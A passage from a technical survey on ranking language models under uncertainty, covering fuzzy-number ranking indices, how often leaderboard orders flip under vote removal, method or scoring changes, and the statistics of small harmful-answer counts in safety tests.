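Researchers first compared indices on hand-picked examples. Bortolan and Degani's *A review of some methods for ranking fuzzy subsets* (1985) tested methods by Watson, Yager, Chang and others on 20 such examples. A reviewer quoted in the paper's catalogue entry called it "controversial and risky" to judge methods this way, arguing that membership functions mean different things in different applications, so there is no general standard for the right order.

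Later authors reused such examples to show where methods give different rankings. In *Note on ranking fuzzy triangular numbers*, Facchinetti, Muzzioli and Ghiselli Ricci (1998) tabulated the results of existing methods and their own. From this table, dos Santos Filho counts 14 methods that rank P above Q and five that rank Q above P. The five include Dubois and Prade's possibility and strict necessity, which agrees with the calculation above.

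Methods also rank triangles with the same centre but different widths differently. For (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), seven of the 19 methods rank the wider one first, six rank the narrower one first and six rank them equally. Choosing a method here amounts to choosing an attitude to risk. Two of the methods make this explicit. The pessimistic one orders triangles (a, b, c) by a + b, and the optimistic one orders them by b + c.

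A few methods misrank even easy cases. Cheng's method uses the distance from the origin to the centroid, which ignores sign, and it ranks (−0.5, −0.3, −0.1) above (0.1, 0.3, 0.5). This can matter for benchmarks because differences between scores are often negative, even though the scores themselves rarely are. Lee and Chen's method ranks (0.28, 0.48, 0.68) above the exact number 0.7, which is higher than any value the triangle can take.

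Brunelli and Mezei (2013), in *How different are ranking methods for fuzzy numbers?*, ran numerical simulations to find out how often methods would disagree in ordinary use, which examples chosen to be difficult can't show. They found that some methods are very similar and others are outliers. Plots in *A companion to "How different are ranking methods for fuzzy numbers?"* (2013) compare 14 methods, two at a time, on 1,000 random trapezoidal numbers, whose most plausible values form a range instead of a single point. Random numbers between 0 and 1 often lie far apart, so the methods probably agree more on them than on close pairs, where a user most needs a ranking method.

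Some methods also differ only in their formulas. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking methods for fuzzy numbers*, proved a conjecture by Brunelli and Mezei that one method by Yager and one by Nakamura always give the same ranking. A majority such as 14 to 5 is therefore weak evidence for P, since several of the 14 may encode the same preference in different formulas.

### Properties that conflict

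Another way to choose an index is to list the properties it should have. *Criteria for evaluating fuzzy ranking methods* (Yuan, 1991) uses four broad criteria: how well a method represents fuzzy preferences, whether its ordering is rational, whether it can distinguish similar numbers, and whether it is robust. Wang and Kerre's properties are more formal. As dos Santos Filho restates them for triangular fuzzy numbers, the order must be transitive, and two numbers that each rank at least as high as the other must count as equivalent. Adding the same fuzzy number to both sides, or multiplying both by the same positive number, must preserve the order. If every value of one number is below every value of another, the first must rank lower.

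The centroid satisfies all of these but treats many different triangles as equal, including the two with centre 0.5. Ranking without ties conflicts with fuzzy arithmetic. Adding two triangles means adding their lowest, most plausible and highest values separately. Subtraction pairs the lowest value of one with the highest of the other, so a triangle minus itself is not zero. For example, (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) minus itself is (−0.2, 0, 0.2).

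That result equals its own negative, so there is no natural way to call it positive or negative, but an order without ties must still place it above or below zero. If it is above, then (−t, 0, t) must be above zero for every positive t, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order. Adding (−0.2, 0, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) gives the wider triangle (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which must then rank above the narrower one. If (−0.2, 0, 0.2) is below zero, the wider triangle must always rank below. An order that avoids ties and respects arithmetic must therefore either always rank the wider of two symmetric triangles with the same center higher or always rank it lower, whether or not the user wants this.

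Even a longer list of conditions doesn't settle whether P or Q ranks higher. In addition to the arithmetic properties, dos Santos Filho requires agreement with the Klir–Yuan order and a weak version of the rule that every number is positive, negative or zero. Exactly two orders meet these conditions and also compare the most plausible values first, and both rank Q above P. A third order meets the same conditions but compares centroids first and then breaks ties, and it ranks P above Q.

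Pairwise methods have a different problem, which is that their degrees of preference might form a cycle. Wang and Kerre's *Reasonable properties for the ordering of fuzzy quantities (II)* (2001) proves that many of the pairwise relations satisfy conditions that rule out cycles, and gives a procedure for deriving a total ranking from them. However, Kou and Xie (2026), in *A Natural Fuzzy Order on Fuzzy Numbers*, note that none of the relations Wang and Kerre examined meets the full definition of a fuzzy order, which requires graded versions of reflexivity, transitivity and antisymmetry. They see a trade-off across the field between methods that rank everything but lose the structure of a proper order and pairwise methods that don't satisfy all of its axioms.

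Kou and Xie construct a relation that does meet the definition. It compares two fuzzy numbers, lower side with lower side and upper side with upper side, and returns the degree, from 0 to 1, to which one number is at least the other. The degree depends on a t-norm, a rule for combining degrees of truth. Under the Łukasiewicz t-norm, it is 1 minus the largest vertical gap by which either pair of sides violates the order, so P is at least Q to degree 0.7 and Q is at least P to degree 0.6. Under the Gödel t-norm, the degrees are 0.57 and 0, so the choice of t-norm affects whether the comparison of the two triangles looks nearly balanced or one-sided. In *Completeness of the Fuzzy Order on Fuzzy Numbers*, Xie (2026) found that this choice also affects whether certain sequences of fuzzy numbers have limits, which matters more for the theory than for ranking.

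### Turning benchmark scores into triangles

For the five models with 500 questions each, the natural triangle uses the score as the most plausible value and the ends of the 95% interval as the lowest and highest. A becomes (75.6, 79.2, 82.8) and D becomes (70.2, 74.0, 77.8). From A to E, each model's three values are higher than the corresponding values of the next model. The Klir–Yuan order therefore already ranks all five models, and any index that respects it returns the order of the scores. This order doesn't show that the ranking of A and B is much less certain than the ranking of D and E.

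An index can change the order only when the intervals are skewed or differ in width. Suppose model G answers 20 of 20 questions right on one benchmark, and model H answers 480 of 500 right on another of the same kind. With 95% Wilson intervals, G's score becomes (83.9, 100, 100) and H's becomes (93.9, 96.0, 97.4).

| Index | G | H | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most plausible value | 100 | 96.0 | G |
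| Centroid | 94.6 | 95.8 | H |
| Yager's average | 96.0 | 95.8 | G |
| Chen's index | 0.75 | 0.72 | G |
| Pessimistic, (a + b)/2 | 91.9 | 95.0 | H |
| Optimistic, (b + c)/2 | 100 | 96.7 | G |

The data don't show which model is better, because a model with a true score of 96% would get 20 out of 20 about 44% of the time. A rank interval would allow for either order. Each index gives only one order, and a developer could choose whichever formula favours its own model.

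The evaluator also chooses the width of the triangles. With 68% Wilson intervals, G becomes (95.2, 100, 100) and H becomes (95.0, 96.0, 96.8). Their centroids are 98.4 and 95.9, so G ranks first instead of H. Fuzzy theory does not determine which confidence level to use.

Membership also differs from probability. A's triangle gives zero membership to any score outside its 95% interval, even though such scores are possible. A membership of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance either. The level cut at 0.5 is about as wide as a one-standard-error bar, so it would contain the true score about two-thirds of the time. Level cuts can be converted to probabilities this way for a single score with a symmetric triangle built from a normal interval. But the index combines all the cuts into one number, and the calculation doesn't give an error rate for the resulting order.

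Fuzzy arithmetic also loses the pairing between models. Subtracting D's triangle from A's gives a difference of 5.2 points with a range from −2.2 to 12.6. This range is about twice as wide as the paired interval because it combines the best case for one model with the worst case for the other. Separate triangles don't record which questions both models got wrong, so no index calculated from them can recover the paired result.

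A cautious buyer may have good reason to rank models by their worst case, as the pessimistic index does, but that worst case depends on the chosen confidence level. A decision rule with a stated loss, like those Gu and Koenker use, separates the buyer's attitude to risk from the evidence about the models.

### Ratings without a sampling model

The case for fuzzy numbers is stronger when the data are opinions. If three engineers describe a model's documentation as "good", they have not drawn a sample from a population of documentation, and asking more engineers would not necessarily bring the ratings closer to a true value. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) lists imprecise concepts and human judgments among the typical uses of fuzzy sets. It covers dozens of methods for ranking options on several criteria.

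Wang and Deng illustrate the usual first step, which is to translate words into triangles:

| Word | Triangle | Centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | (0.75, 1, 1) | 0.917 |
| Large | (0.5, 0.75, 1) | 0.75 |
| Moderate | (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) | 0.5 |
| Small | (0, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| None | (0, 0, 0.25) | 0.083 |

The analyst then multiplies each rating by the weight of its criterion, adds the results and ranks the totals. Suppose a buyer gives answer quality a weight of 0.6 and ease of integration a weight of 0.4. One model scores "large" on quality and "small" on integration, for a total of (0.30, 0.55, 0.80). Another scores "moderate" on both, for a total of (0.25, 0.50, 0.75). The first model ranks higher under any index that respects the Klir–Yuan order. If the weight on quality fell below 0.5, the second would rank higher. In this example, the ranking therefore depends more on the buyer's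 weights than on the choice of index.

The fuzzy calculation is also unnecessary when the weights and centroids are fixed. The centroid of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the centroids, so the analyst could replace each word with the number in the last column and get the same ranking. Those numbers depend on how the analyst drew the triangles. A model with one "perfect" and one "moderate" rating averages 0.708, while a model with two "large" ratings averages 0.75. They would tie on an ordinary five-point scale, and they differ here only because the triangle for "perfect" cannot extend above 1.

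Experts can avoid an imposed shape by giving intervals, such as "6 to 8 out of 10". Gunn, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2020), in *Methods of ranking for aggregated fuzzy numbers from interval-valued data*, set a value's membership to the share of experts whose intervals contain it. If four of five experts give intervals that contain 7, then 7 has a membership of 0.8. This measures agreement among the experts, not the chance that 7 is correct.

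Ranking such numbers is still difficult. Gunn and colleagues tested two existing similarity measures on ten invented films, ranking each film higher the more its ratings resembled a perfect set and the less they resembled the worst possible set. One measure depends on overlap, so it gave no result for a film that every critic rated exactly 8, because those ratings overlapped with neither set. The other compares shapes as well as positions. It ranked a film with mixed ratings between 8 and 10 above one that all five critics rated 10, because unanimous 10s have the same shape as unanimous 1s, the worst possible set. One replacement that Gunn and colleagues propose ranks numbers by centroid and breaks ties in favour of the smaller perimeter, which they describe as relatively risk-averse.

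An expert may also be unsure about the ranks themselves. *Fuzzy Rankings* (Mazurek, 2017) lets an expert give each option a degree of membership in each place, such as 0.7 for first and 0.3 for second. The degrees must add up to 1 for every option and for every place. Bootstrap rank distributions meet the same condition, so the two kinds of table can look identical, but in Mazurek's table 0.7 is how strongly an expert leans towards putting an option first, or the share of a panel that put it first.

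Dos Santos Filho, Wang and Deng, and Gunn and colleagues test their methods on numerical examples, verbal ratings or review scores, not on language-model benchmarks. Their results therefore give little evidence about whether a fuzzy index would help someone choose a model. An evaluator could check this by splitting the data in half, as Xu and colleagues did, and comparing how well the index and the raw scores from one half predict the order of the models on the other. For expert ratings, the evaluator could compare the predictions with a new panel's ratings, or with the buyer's satisfaction after using the chosen model.

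## How often published orders change

Two models can swap places on a leaderboard when an evaluator collects new questions or votes, removes some of the existing ones, combines the same results with another ranking method, or changes the rule for marking answers. Researchers have studied all four changes, but the percentages they report measure different things.

### Four kinds of flip

In the five-model example, A leads B by 396 right answers to 394. Suppose that only A is right on 41 questions and only B on 39.

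The order flips under fresh random data when B outscores A on new questions of the same kind. If the true scores equal the observed ones, the probability of a flip on a new 500-question benchmark is about 39%. Xu and colleagues use rank distributions to estimate probabilities of this kind for every rank.

An analyst can also look for the fewest results whose removal would reverse the order. The minimum here is three questions, or 0.6% of the benchmark, because removing three of the 41 that only A got right puts B ahead. This is a worst case, not a probability, because the analyst picks the questions for their effect.

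Switching to another ranking method changes only the formula that combines the results. B might lead, for example, under a formula that gives extra weight to hard questions. The fuzzy indices that order the triangles P and Q differently also differ only in their formulas. Studies that compare ranking methods usually report the share of pairs that change order, or a correlation between whole rankings.

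Using a different scoring rule changes the results themselves. If the marking software had rejected three correct answers from B because of their format, fixing the software would raise B's score to 397 and put it ahead. Error bars calculated from the old marks would not account for this change.

The 39% is therefore a share of possible benchmarks and the 0.6% is a share of questions, while studies of methods and scoring rules mostly count pairs of models. Rates for the same kind of change can also differ because they cover different pairs. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but only 19 of those pairs are adjacent in the ranking, and adjacent models swap places most easily.

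Many studies count the pairs of models that a significance test fails to separate, rather than how often a pair's order would flip on a fresh benchmark. A pair with a z-score just under 1.96 counts as unsettled at the 5% level, but if its observed gap were the true one, only about 2.5% of fresh benchmarks would reverse its order.

### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal changes the top of a Bradley–Terry leaderboard. Nobody could try every subset of tens of thousands of votes, so they first predict which votes matter most. If each vote has a weight of 1, the fitted gap between models i and j changes smoothly as one weight falls towards 0, and its slope predicts the effect of dropping that vote:

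change in gap from dropping vote n ≈ −xᵢⱼᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

Here yₙ is the result of the vote (1 or 0), pₙ is the fitted probability of a 1, and H is the curvature of the log-likelihood. The vector xₙ has a 1 for the first model in the vote, a −1 for its opponent and zeros elsewhere, and xᵢⱼ is defined the same way for the pair under test. The term yₙ − pₙ is largest in magnitude for upsets, so they tend to matter most.

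The full procedure is:

1. Fit the ratings to all the votes. List every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside, starting with the closest pair.
2. For each pair, predict the effect of dropping each vote, and select the votes whose removal would hurt the higher model most, up to a chosen share of the data.
3. Remove those votes, refit the ratings exactly, and check whether the order has reversed.

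An exact refit confirms every reported flip, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would cause the same flip, because votes with little individual effect may have a large effect together. The counts below are therefore upper limits on the number of votes needed.

| Data | Votes | Removed to change first place | Removed to change who shares first place under confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
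| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

In a historical dataset of Chatbot Arena votes, two preview versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. Removing two votes swapped them. Removing one vote changed the top ten and removing three changed the top five, but changing the top three required removing 29.

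Both votes that decided first place were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker models. One prompt was about making Python classes installable with pip, and the other was about C++ projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it chose the GPT-4 answer both times.

That does not justify deleting the votes. The method selects surprising results by design, and a model that beats weak opponents 90% of the time should still lose to them one time in ten. Deleting one model's unlucky losses while keeping other models' would bias the ranking in that model's favour.

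### How a tiny lead produces fragility

Huang and colleagues also deleted 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. On Chatbot Arena's human votes, the top model stayed first in 77% of these trials, and in 97% when they deleted only 0.1% of the votes. On every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials.

The 77% implies a lead of about 0.07 standard errors. Deleting a random share α of independent votes shifts an estimated gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(α/(1 − α)) standard errors, which is 0.10 for 1%, and a lead of about 0.07 would survive 77% of such shifts. If that were also the true gap, a fresh dataset of the same size would put the other model first about 47% of the time.

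The same lead looks very different under three measures. Removing 0.003% of votes can reverse it in the worst case, while 23% of random deletions and nearly half of fresh datasets reverse it. A confidence interval for the gap would already have shown that the order of the top two was close to a coin toss.

The share of votes that must be removed to reverse an order also depends on the size of the dataset. If two evenly matched models have n direct votes and the leader is z standard errors ahead, the leader has about z√n more wins than losses. Removing slightly more than that many wins reverses the order, so the share is about z/√n. For a lead that is just significant, this is 6.2% of 1,000 votes but only 0.6% of 100,000. A lead in a larger dataset can therefore look more fragile by this measure even when the evidence for it is equally strong.

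Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert voters and 80 carefully designed questions. The size of the lead and the number of models could also explain much of the difference. MT-bench compares only six models, so a larger share of its votes involves the top two. When Huang and colleagues excluded the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes to change first place, and when they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games also changed the top team, although that ranking doesn't depend on votes.

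The removal test adds to a confidence interval by showing how many votes would have to be removed to reverse a lead, and which ones to inspect. A confidence interval relies on the votes being a random sample, and it can exclude zero even if a small group of people supplied the decisive votes. With 50,400 wins against 49,600, a lead is significant at the 5% level, but 801 careless or dishonest votes could account for it. The removal test finds that number without assuming that the votes are independent.

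Ranking by confidence intervals usually raised the number of votes that had to be removed to change the order, but the rankings were still sensitive. Under Arena's old overlap rule, a few votes can change which models share first place when two interval endpoints nearly touch. This may be why Search Arena needed fewer removals when ranked by intervals. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends this kind of influence score to other goals, such as narrowing one model's confidence interval with a few well-chosen actions.

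### Gaps too small for the benchmark

For benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, Kotawala asks whether there are enough questions to detect a gap of the size shown. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level is

N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired difference on one question. Kotawala calls a pair resolved if the benchmark has at least N* questions, which is the same as requiring a z-score of at least 2.80. This is stricter than ordinary significance.

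The analysis covers five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Each benchmark gives ten pairs, so there are 40 comparisons, and 11 were unresolved:

| Gap between the models | Comparisons | Unresolved | Unresolved after correcting for 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
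| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Settling the seven closest comparisons would take between 3,375 and 2.4 million questions, but the benchmarks have only between 1,172 and 10,042. The largest figure comes from WinoGrande, where one model correctly answered 121 questions that the other missed, and the other correctly answered 120 that the first missed. That figure is only a rough estimate because it depends on the observed gap, which is very uncertain when the models are this close.

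For one pair of models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, statistical significance depends on the choice of test. Gemma-7B correctly answered 295 questions that Llama-3-8B missed, and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 249 that Gemma-7B missed, which puts Gemma-7B ahead by 0.46 points. The usual McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. Resolving the order would take about 20,000 questions, twice as many as the benchmark has. If the observed gap were the true one, a new set of HellaSwag questions of the same size would reverse the order only about 2% of the time, but it would give another significant result only about half the time.

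Kotawala also examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved. The models in third and fourth place, both from the Calme family, disagreed on only 52 questions.

Allowing for correlation within the benchmark's 14 subjects raised the number of unresolved pairs to six of nine. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points. Establishing that lead would have taken about 430 questions if questions were independent, but it took about 13,600 once correlation was included, because the lead came mainly from certain subjects. Grouping the questions in other ways, such as by difficulty, left between five and nine pairs unresolved.

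More recent benchmarks show how much these counts depend on which models are in the table. On *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which has 413 questions and 13 models, McNemar's test found a significant difference at the 5% level in only two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models. Only one would remain significant after Holm's correction for the 12 tests.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports almost the opposite result. It compared nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise differences remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. That correction is more lenient than Holm's, and most of the 36 pairs are not neighbours, but six of the eight neighbouring pairs were also significant. Both benchmarks measure gaps with similar precision, with standard errors of roughly 2 points. The results differ because neighbouring models are mostly less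 than 3 points apart on the legal benchmark and mostly further apart on the accounting benchmark.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested ten-model leaderboards that use AI judges. Between four and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, and variation between runs of the judge added at most one more unsettled pair.

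### Different ranking methods on the same results

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) applied four ranking methods to the same votes: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko extends Elo by tracking the uncertainty of each rating, which is higher for models with few matches. The Markov-chain method ranks models by how often an imaginary walker visits them as it moves between models, going to the winner of a random match 80% of the time.

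One dataset had 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 matches per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with 501 to 529 matches each. The table shows Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks:

| Methods | Arena (uneven) | SLAM (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
| Elo and Bradley–Terry | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Elo and Glicko | 0.86 | 0.93 |
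| Glicko and Bradley–Terry | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Markov chain and Bradley–Terry | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Glicko and Markov chain | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Elo and Markov chain | 0.74 | 0.89 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.94 means that about 11% of pairs are in opposite orders in the two rankings, and 0.74 means about 23%. The choice of method can therefore change a large part of the ranking when the data are uneven.

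No single method did best on every measure in the study. On the Arena votes, Bradley–Terry preserved the most chains of majority wins, in which A beats B and B beats C, while Elo predicted unseen matches best. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because its rankings depend on its settings and on the order of the votes. On SLAM, even two Elo averages, each over 10,000 random vote orders, ranked a pair of models differently. The researchers recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* repeats that advice.

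Methods agree better on balanced data partly for a mathematical reason. Because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins, if every pair meets n times, then

wᵢ + n/2 = n × F(sᵢ)

where wᵢ is model i's number of wins and F(s) is the sum, over all the models, of the probability that a model of strength s beats each of them. The extra n/2 stands for an imaginary set of matches between model i and itself. F is the same increasing function for every model, so the model with more wins must have the higher strength. Ranking by Bradley–Terry then gives the same order as ranking by win rate.

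The same holds for average scores on a benchmark where every model answers every question. If each question counts as a match between every pair of models, with ties as half wins, then one more right answer turns a loss into a tie, or a tie into a win, against every other model. Each right answer therefore adds the same amount to a model's total, so all three methods must give the same order.

This helps explain the results of the largest comparison. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models on four mathematics competitions, each with 30 questions and 80 runs per question. The other 71 methods had a mean Kendall's tau of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by average score, depending on the competition, which means that about five to seven of the 190 pairs of models were in a different order. Between 19 and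 34 methods gave exactly the same order as the average. Some methods must agree on data like these, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A few methods, mainly certain voting rules and methods that weight questions by difficulty, gave quite different rankings, with tau between 0.68 and 0.79. At 0.68, about 30 pairs of models change order. These methods can be stable and still rank models by something other than average accuracy. On the pooled questions, for instance, the ranking from one version of Nanson's voting rule changed least between one run and 80 runs, but it agreed less well with the ranking by average score.

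The number of runs mattered more than the choice among most methods. With one run per question, even the best method for each competition produced a ranking with a tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 against the 80-run ranking, so 7% to 11% of pairs of models were in a different order. These figures cover only repeated runs on the same 30 questions, and new questions would cause further changes.

### Task weights and new entrants

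Changing how much each task counts often changes a ranking only slightly. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on building interactive dashboards. Bradley–Terry, average win rate and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of Bradley–Terry's logistic one, all gave the same order. Giving each topic equal weight swapped one of the 28 pairs, DeepSeek and Gemini, whose intervals overlap. Removing any one topic changed the order of at most two pairs.

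*FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on financial tasks with nine measures, six of which come from an AI judge. Giving the six judge measures the same total weight as the other three swaps one of the 78 pairs of models in the published ranking, for a tau of 0.974. Using the median of the nine measures also gives a tau of 0.974.

Some ranking rules let a new model reverse the order of two others. Suppose models are ordered by their average rank across five tasks, and X beats Y on three of them. X averages 1.4 and Y averages 1.6, so X leads. If a third model then places between them on the two tasks that Y wins, and last on the other three, X's average worsens to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6. Y now leads, although neither model's results have changed.

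*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) measured this effect on GIFT-Eval, a leaderboard for models that forecast time series. When models were ordered by average rank, 14 of 141 updates caused a total of 20 reversals between pairs of top-ten models, even though neither model in the pair had been run again. Two versions of one vendor's model swapped places on 31 July 2026 and swapped back a week later. Ranking by the geometric mean of the scores would have caused no such reversals, because a model's geometric mean depends only on its own results.

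Average rank has the advantage of resisting manipulation of individual tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) counts how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks someone would have to manipulate to put a model in first place. The median was 21 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under the median score. Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. It gives the same order as average rank if every model runs every task and there are no ties, so new entrants can also reverse the order of existing models under mean win rate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone could exploit this by adding many models slightly weaker than the one they want to promote.

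### Corrections to the scoring rule

Errors in scoring can move models much further. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard included MATH-Hard, which has 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Models had to end each answer with a fixed sentence, from which software extracted the result. The software marked many correct answers wrong because the model had put its result in a box, used a different closing sentence, or written a set or matrix that the software could not read.

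Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company corrected the marking and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. On average, models were credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. The order changed because the gains were very uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, and Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking.

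In the overall ranking, which averages several benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. That is about 5% of the list, and a modest change in score can move a model past hundreds of others with similar scores. Hugging Face did not report how many pairs changed order.

The correction is right for anyone who wants to know how well a model does mathematics, but someone whose software needs answers in a fixed format might still care about the failures the old rule counted.

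Smaller changes can also alter rankings. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) changed the order of answer choices or the method of selecting a model's answer on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, and some models moved by as many as eight places. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) found that using substitute labels for success or different rules for weighing cost could change which system ranked first on agent leaderboards.

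Rankings can agree much less when researchers measure the same ability in different ways. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared nine methods of measuring how persuasive 15 models are. The average correlation between two methods' rankings was 0.24, and the highest was 0.73. Correcting for measurement noise raised the average only to 0.28, so most of the disagreement must come from differences in what the methods measure. Much of the agreement came from the smallest models, which most methods ranked near the bottom.

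Some reversals after rescoring are due to chance, especially if the new rule uses fewer questions. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) accounts for this. It rescores models on questions whose difficulty varies little between model families, and measures how often pairs within one point of each other reverse order. It then subtracts the reversal rate on random question sets of the same length and content mix, so that the effect of a shorter test isn't mistaken for an effect of the new rule.

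### Flip rates side by side

The table lists the main results. It includes one study from outside AI model leaderboards, *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026), because that study reports a direct reversal rate for a change in evaluation setup.

| Study | Data | Kind of change | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
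| Kotawala | Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | Fresh data | Comparisons below the 80% detection target | 11 of 40 |
| Yang and Chen | Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | Fresh data | Leads over the next model that are not significant | 391 of 394 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 13 models | Fresh data | Neighbouring pairs not significant | 10 of 12 |
| *APEX-Accounting* | 9 models | Fresh data | All pairs not significant | 2 of 36 |
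| Huang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, human votes | Random removal of 1% | Deletions that changed first place | 23 of 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | Chatbot Arena to MT-bench, human votes | Most influential votes removed | Votes needed to change first place | 0.003% to 2.74% |
| Daynauth and colleagues | Arena votes, 57 models | Ranking method | Rank correlation between methods | 0.74 to 0.94 |
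| Hariri and colleagues | Four mathematics competitions, 20 models | Ranking method | Average share of pairs reversed | 2% to 3% |
| *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* | GIFT-Eval | New entrants under average rank | Updates that reversed a top-ten pair | 14 of 141 |
| *DashArena* | 8 models | Equal topic weights | Pairs reversed | 1 of 28 |
| *FinTrace* | 13 models | Equal weights for groups of measures | Pairs reversed | 1 of 78 |
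| Hugging Face | 3,751 models | Scoring rule | Largest rises in overall rank | 200 places or more |
| *Quantifying Ranking Instability* | Gene-network methods | Set of candidate answers | Pairs reversed | 22 of 135 |

The first four rows count unsettled pairs, so they show where a flip is plausible, not how often one would occur. Averaging the rows that count reversed pairs would mean little, because the rate can vary widely within a single study. In the gene-network study, it ranged from none of 15 pairs for kidney data to six of 15 for immune data.

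No known study has measured how often orders flip across a representative set of published leaderboards. Xu and colleagues' audit of top tiers is one of the broadest, but its 14 benchmarks came from only five families. The winners' success rates in *The Leaderboard Lottery* concern only first place. Most other studies examine a single leaderboard, often one the researchers built or one with public question-level results.

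A representative survey would have to draw leaderboards at random from a list of those in use, including safety rankings, and obtain question-level results or votes for each. It would also have to fix the alternative methods and scoring rules before looking at the results, since a researcher who tries enough alternatives can usually find one that reverses a close pair. Reporting the share of neighbouring pairs that reverse separately from the share of all pairs that reverse would make the rates comparable across leaderboards.

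## Ordering models by safety test results

A safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts how often the model complies. For a well-trained model the count may be two, one or zero, which leaves little data for ranking. A judge, usually another AI model, decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes can also change the ranking. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model may do far more damage than wrongly delaying a safe one. In the rankings below, rank 1 is the model with the lowest rate of harmful answers.

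### What a clean result rules out

If a model answers harmfully with probability p, it gets through n independent requests without a harmful answer with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit after a clean result is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 test requests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.75%, so it could still answer about one request in 134 harmfully.

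| Requests | Upper limit after no harmful answers | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% | 90% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | <0.1% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

Suppose a second model gives two harmful answers to the same 400 requests. Its rate is 0.5%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.06% to 1.8%. The two models differ on only two requests, and chance alone would put both harmful answers on the same model half the time, so the results do not establish an order. If every differing request counts against the same model, a single pair needs at least six such requests for significance at the 5% level, and a table of five models needs nine under the 20-test procedure. If the first model never answered harmfully and the second did so 0.5% of the time, an evaluator would need about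 1,600 requests to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six harmful answers.

Comparisons are harder still when both models sometimes fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the 400 requests of HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, give an 18.7% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 requests per model if each model gets a separate set. Giving both models the same requests could reduce that number to about 1,300, but only if every request that gets a harmful answer from the safer model also gets one from the other.

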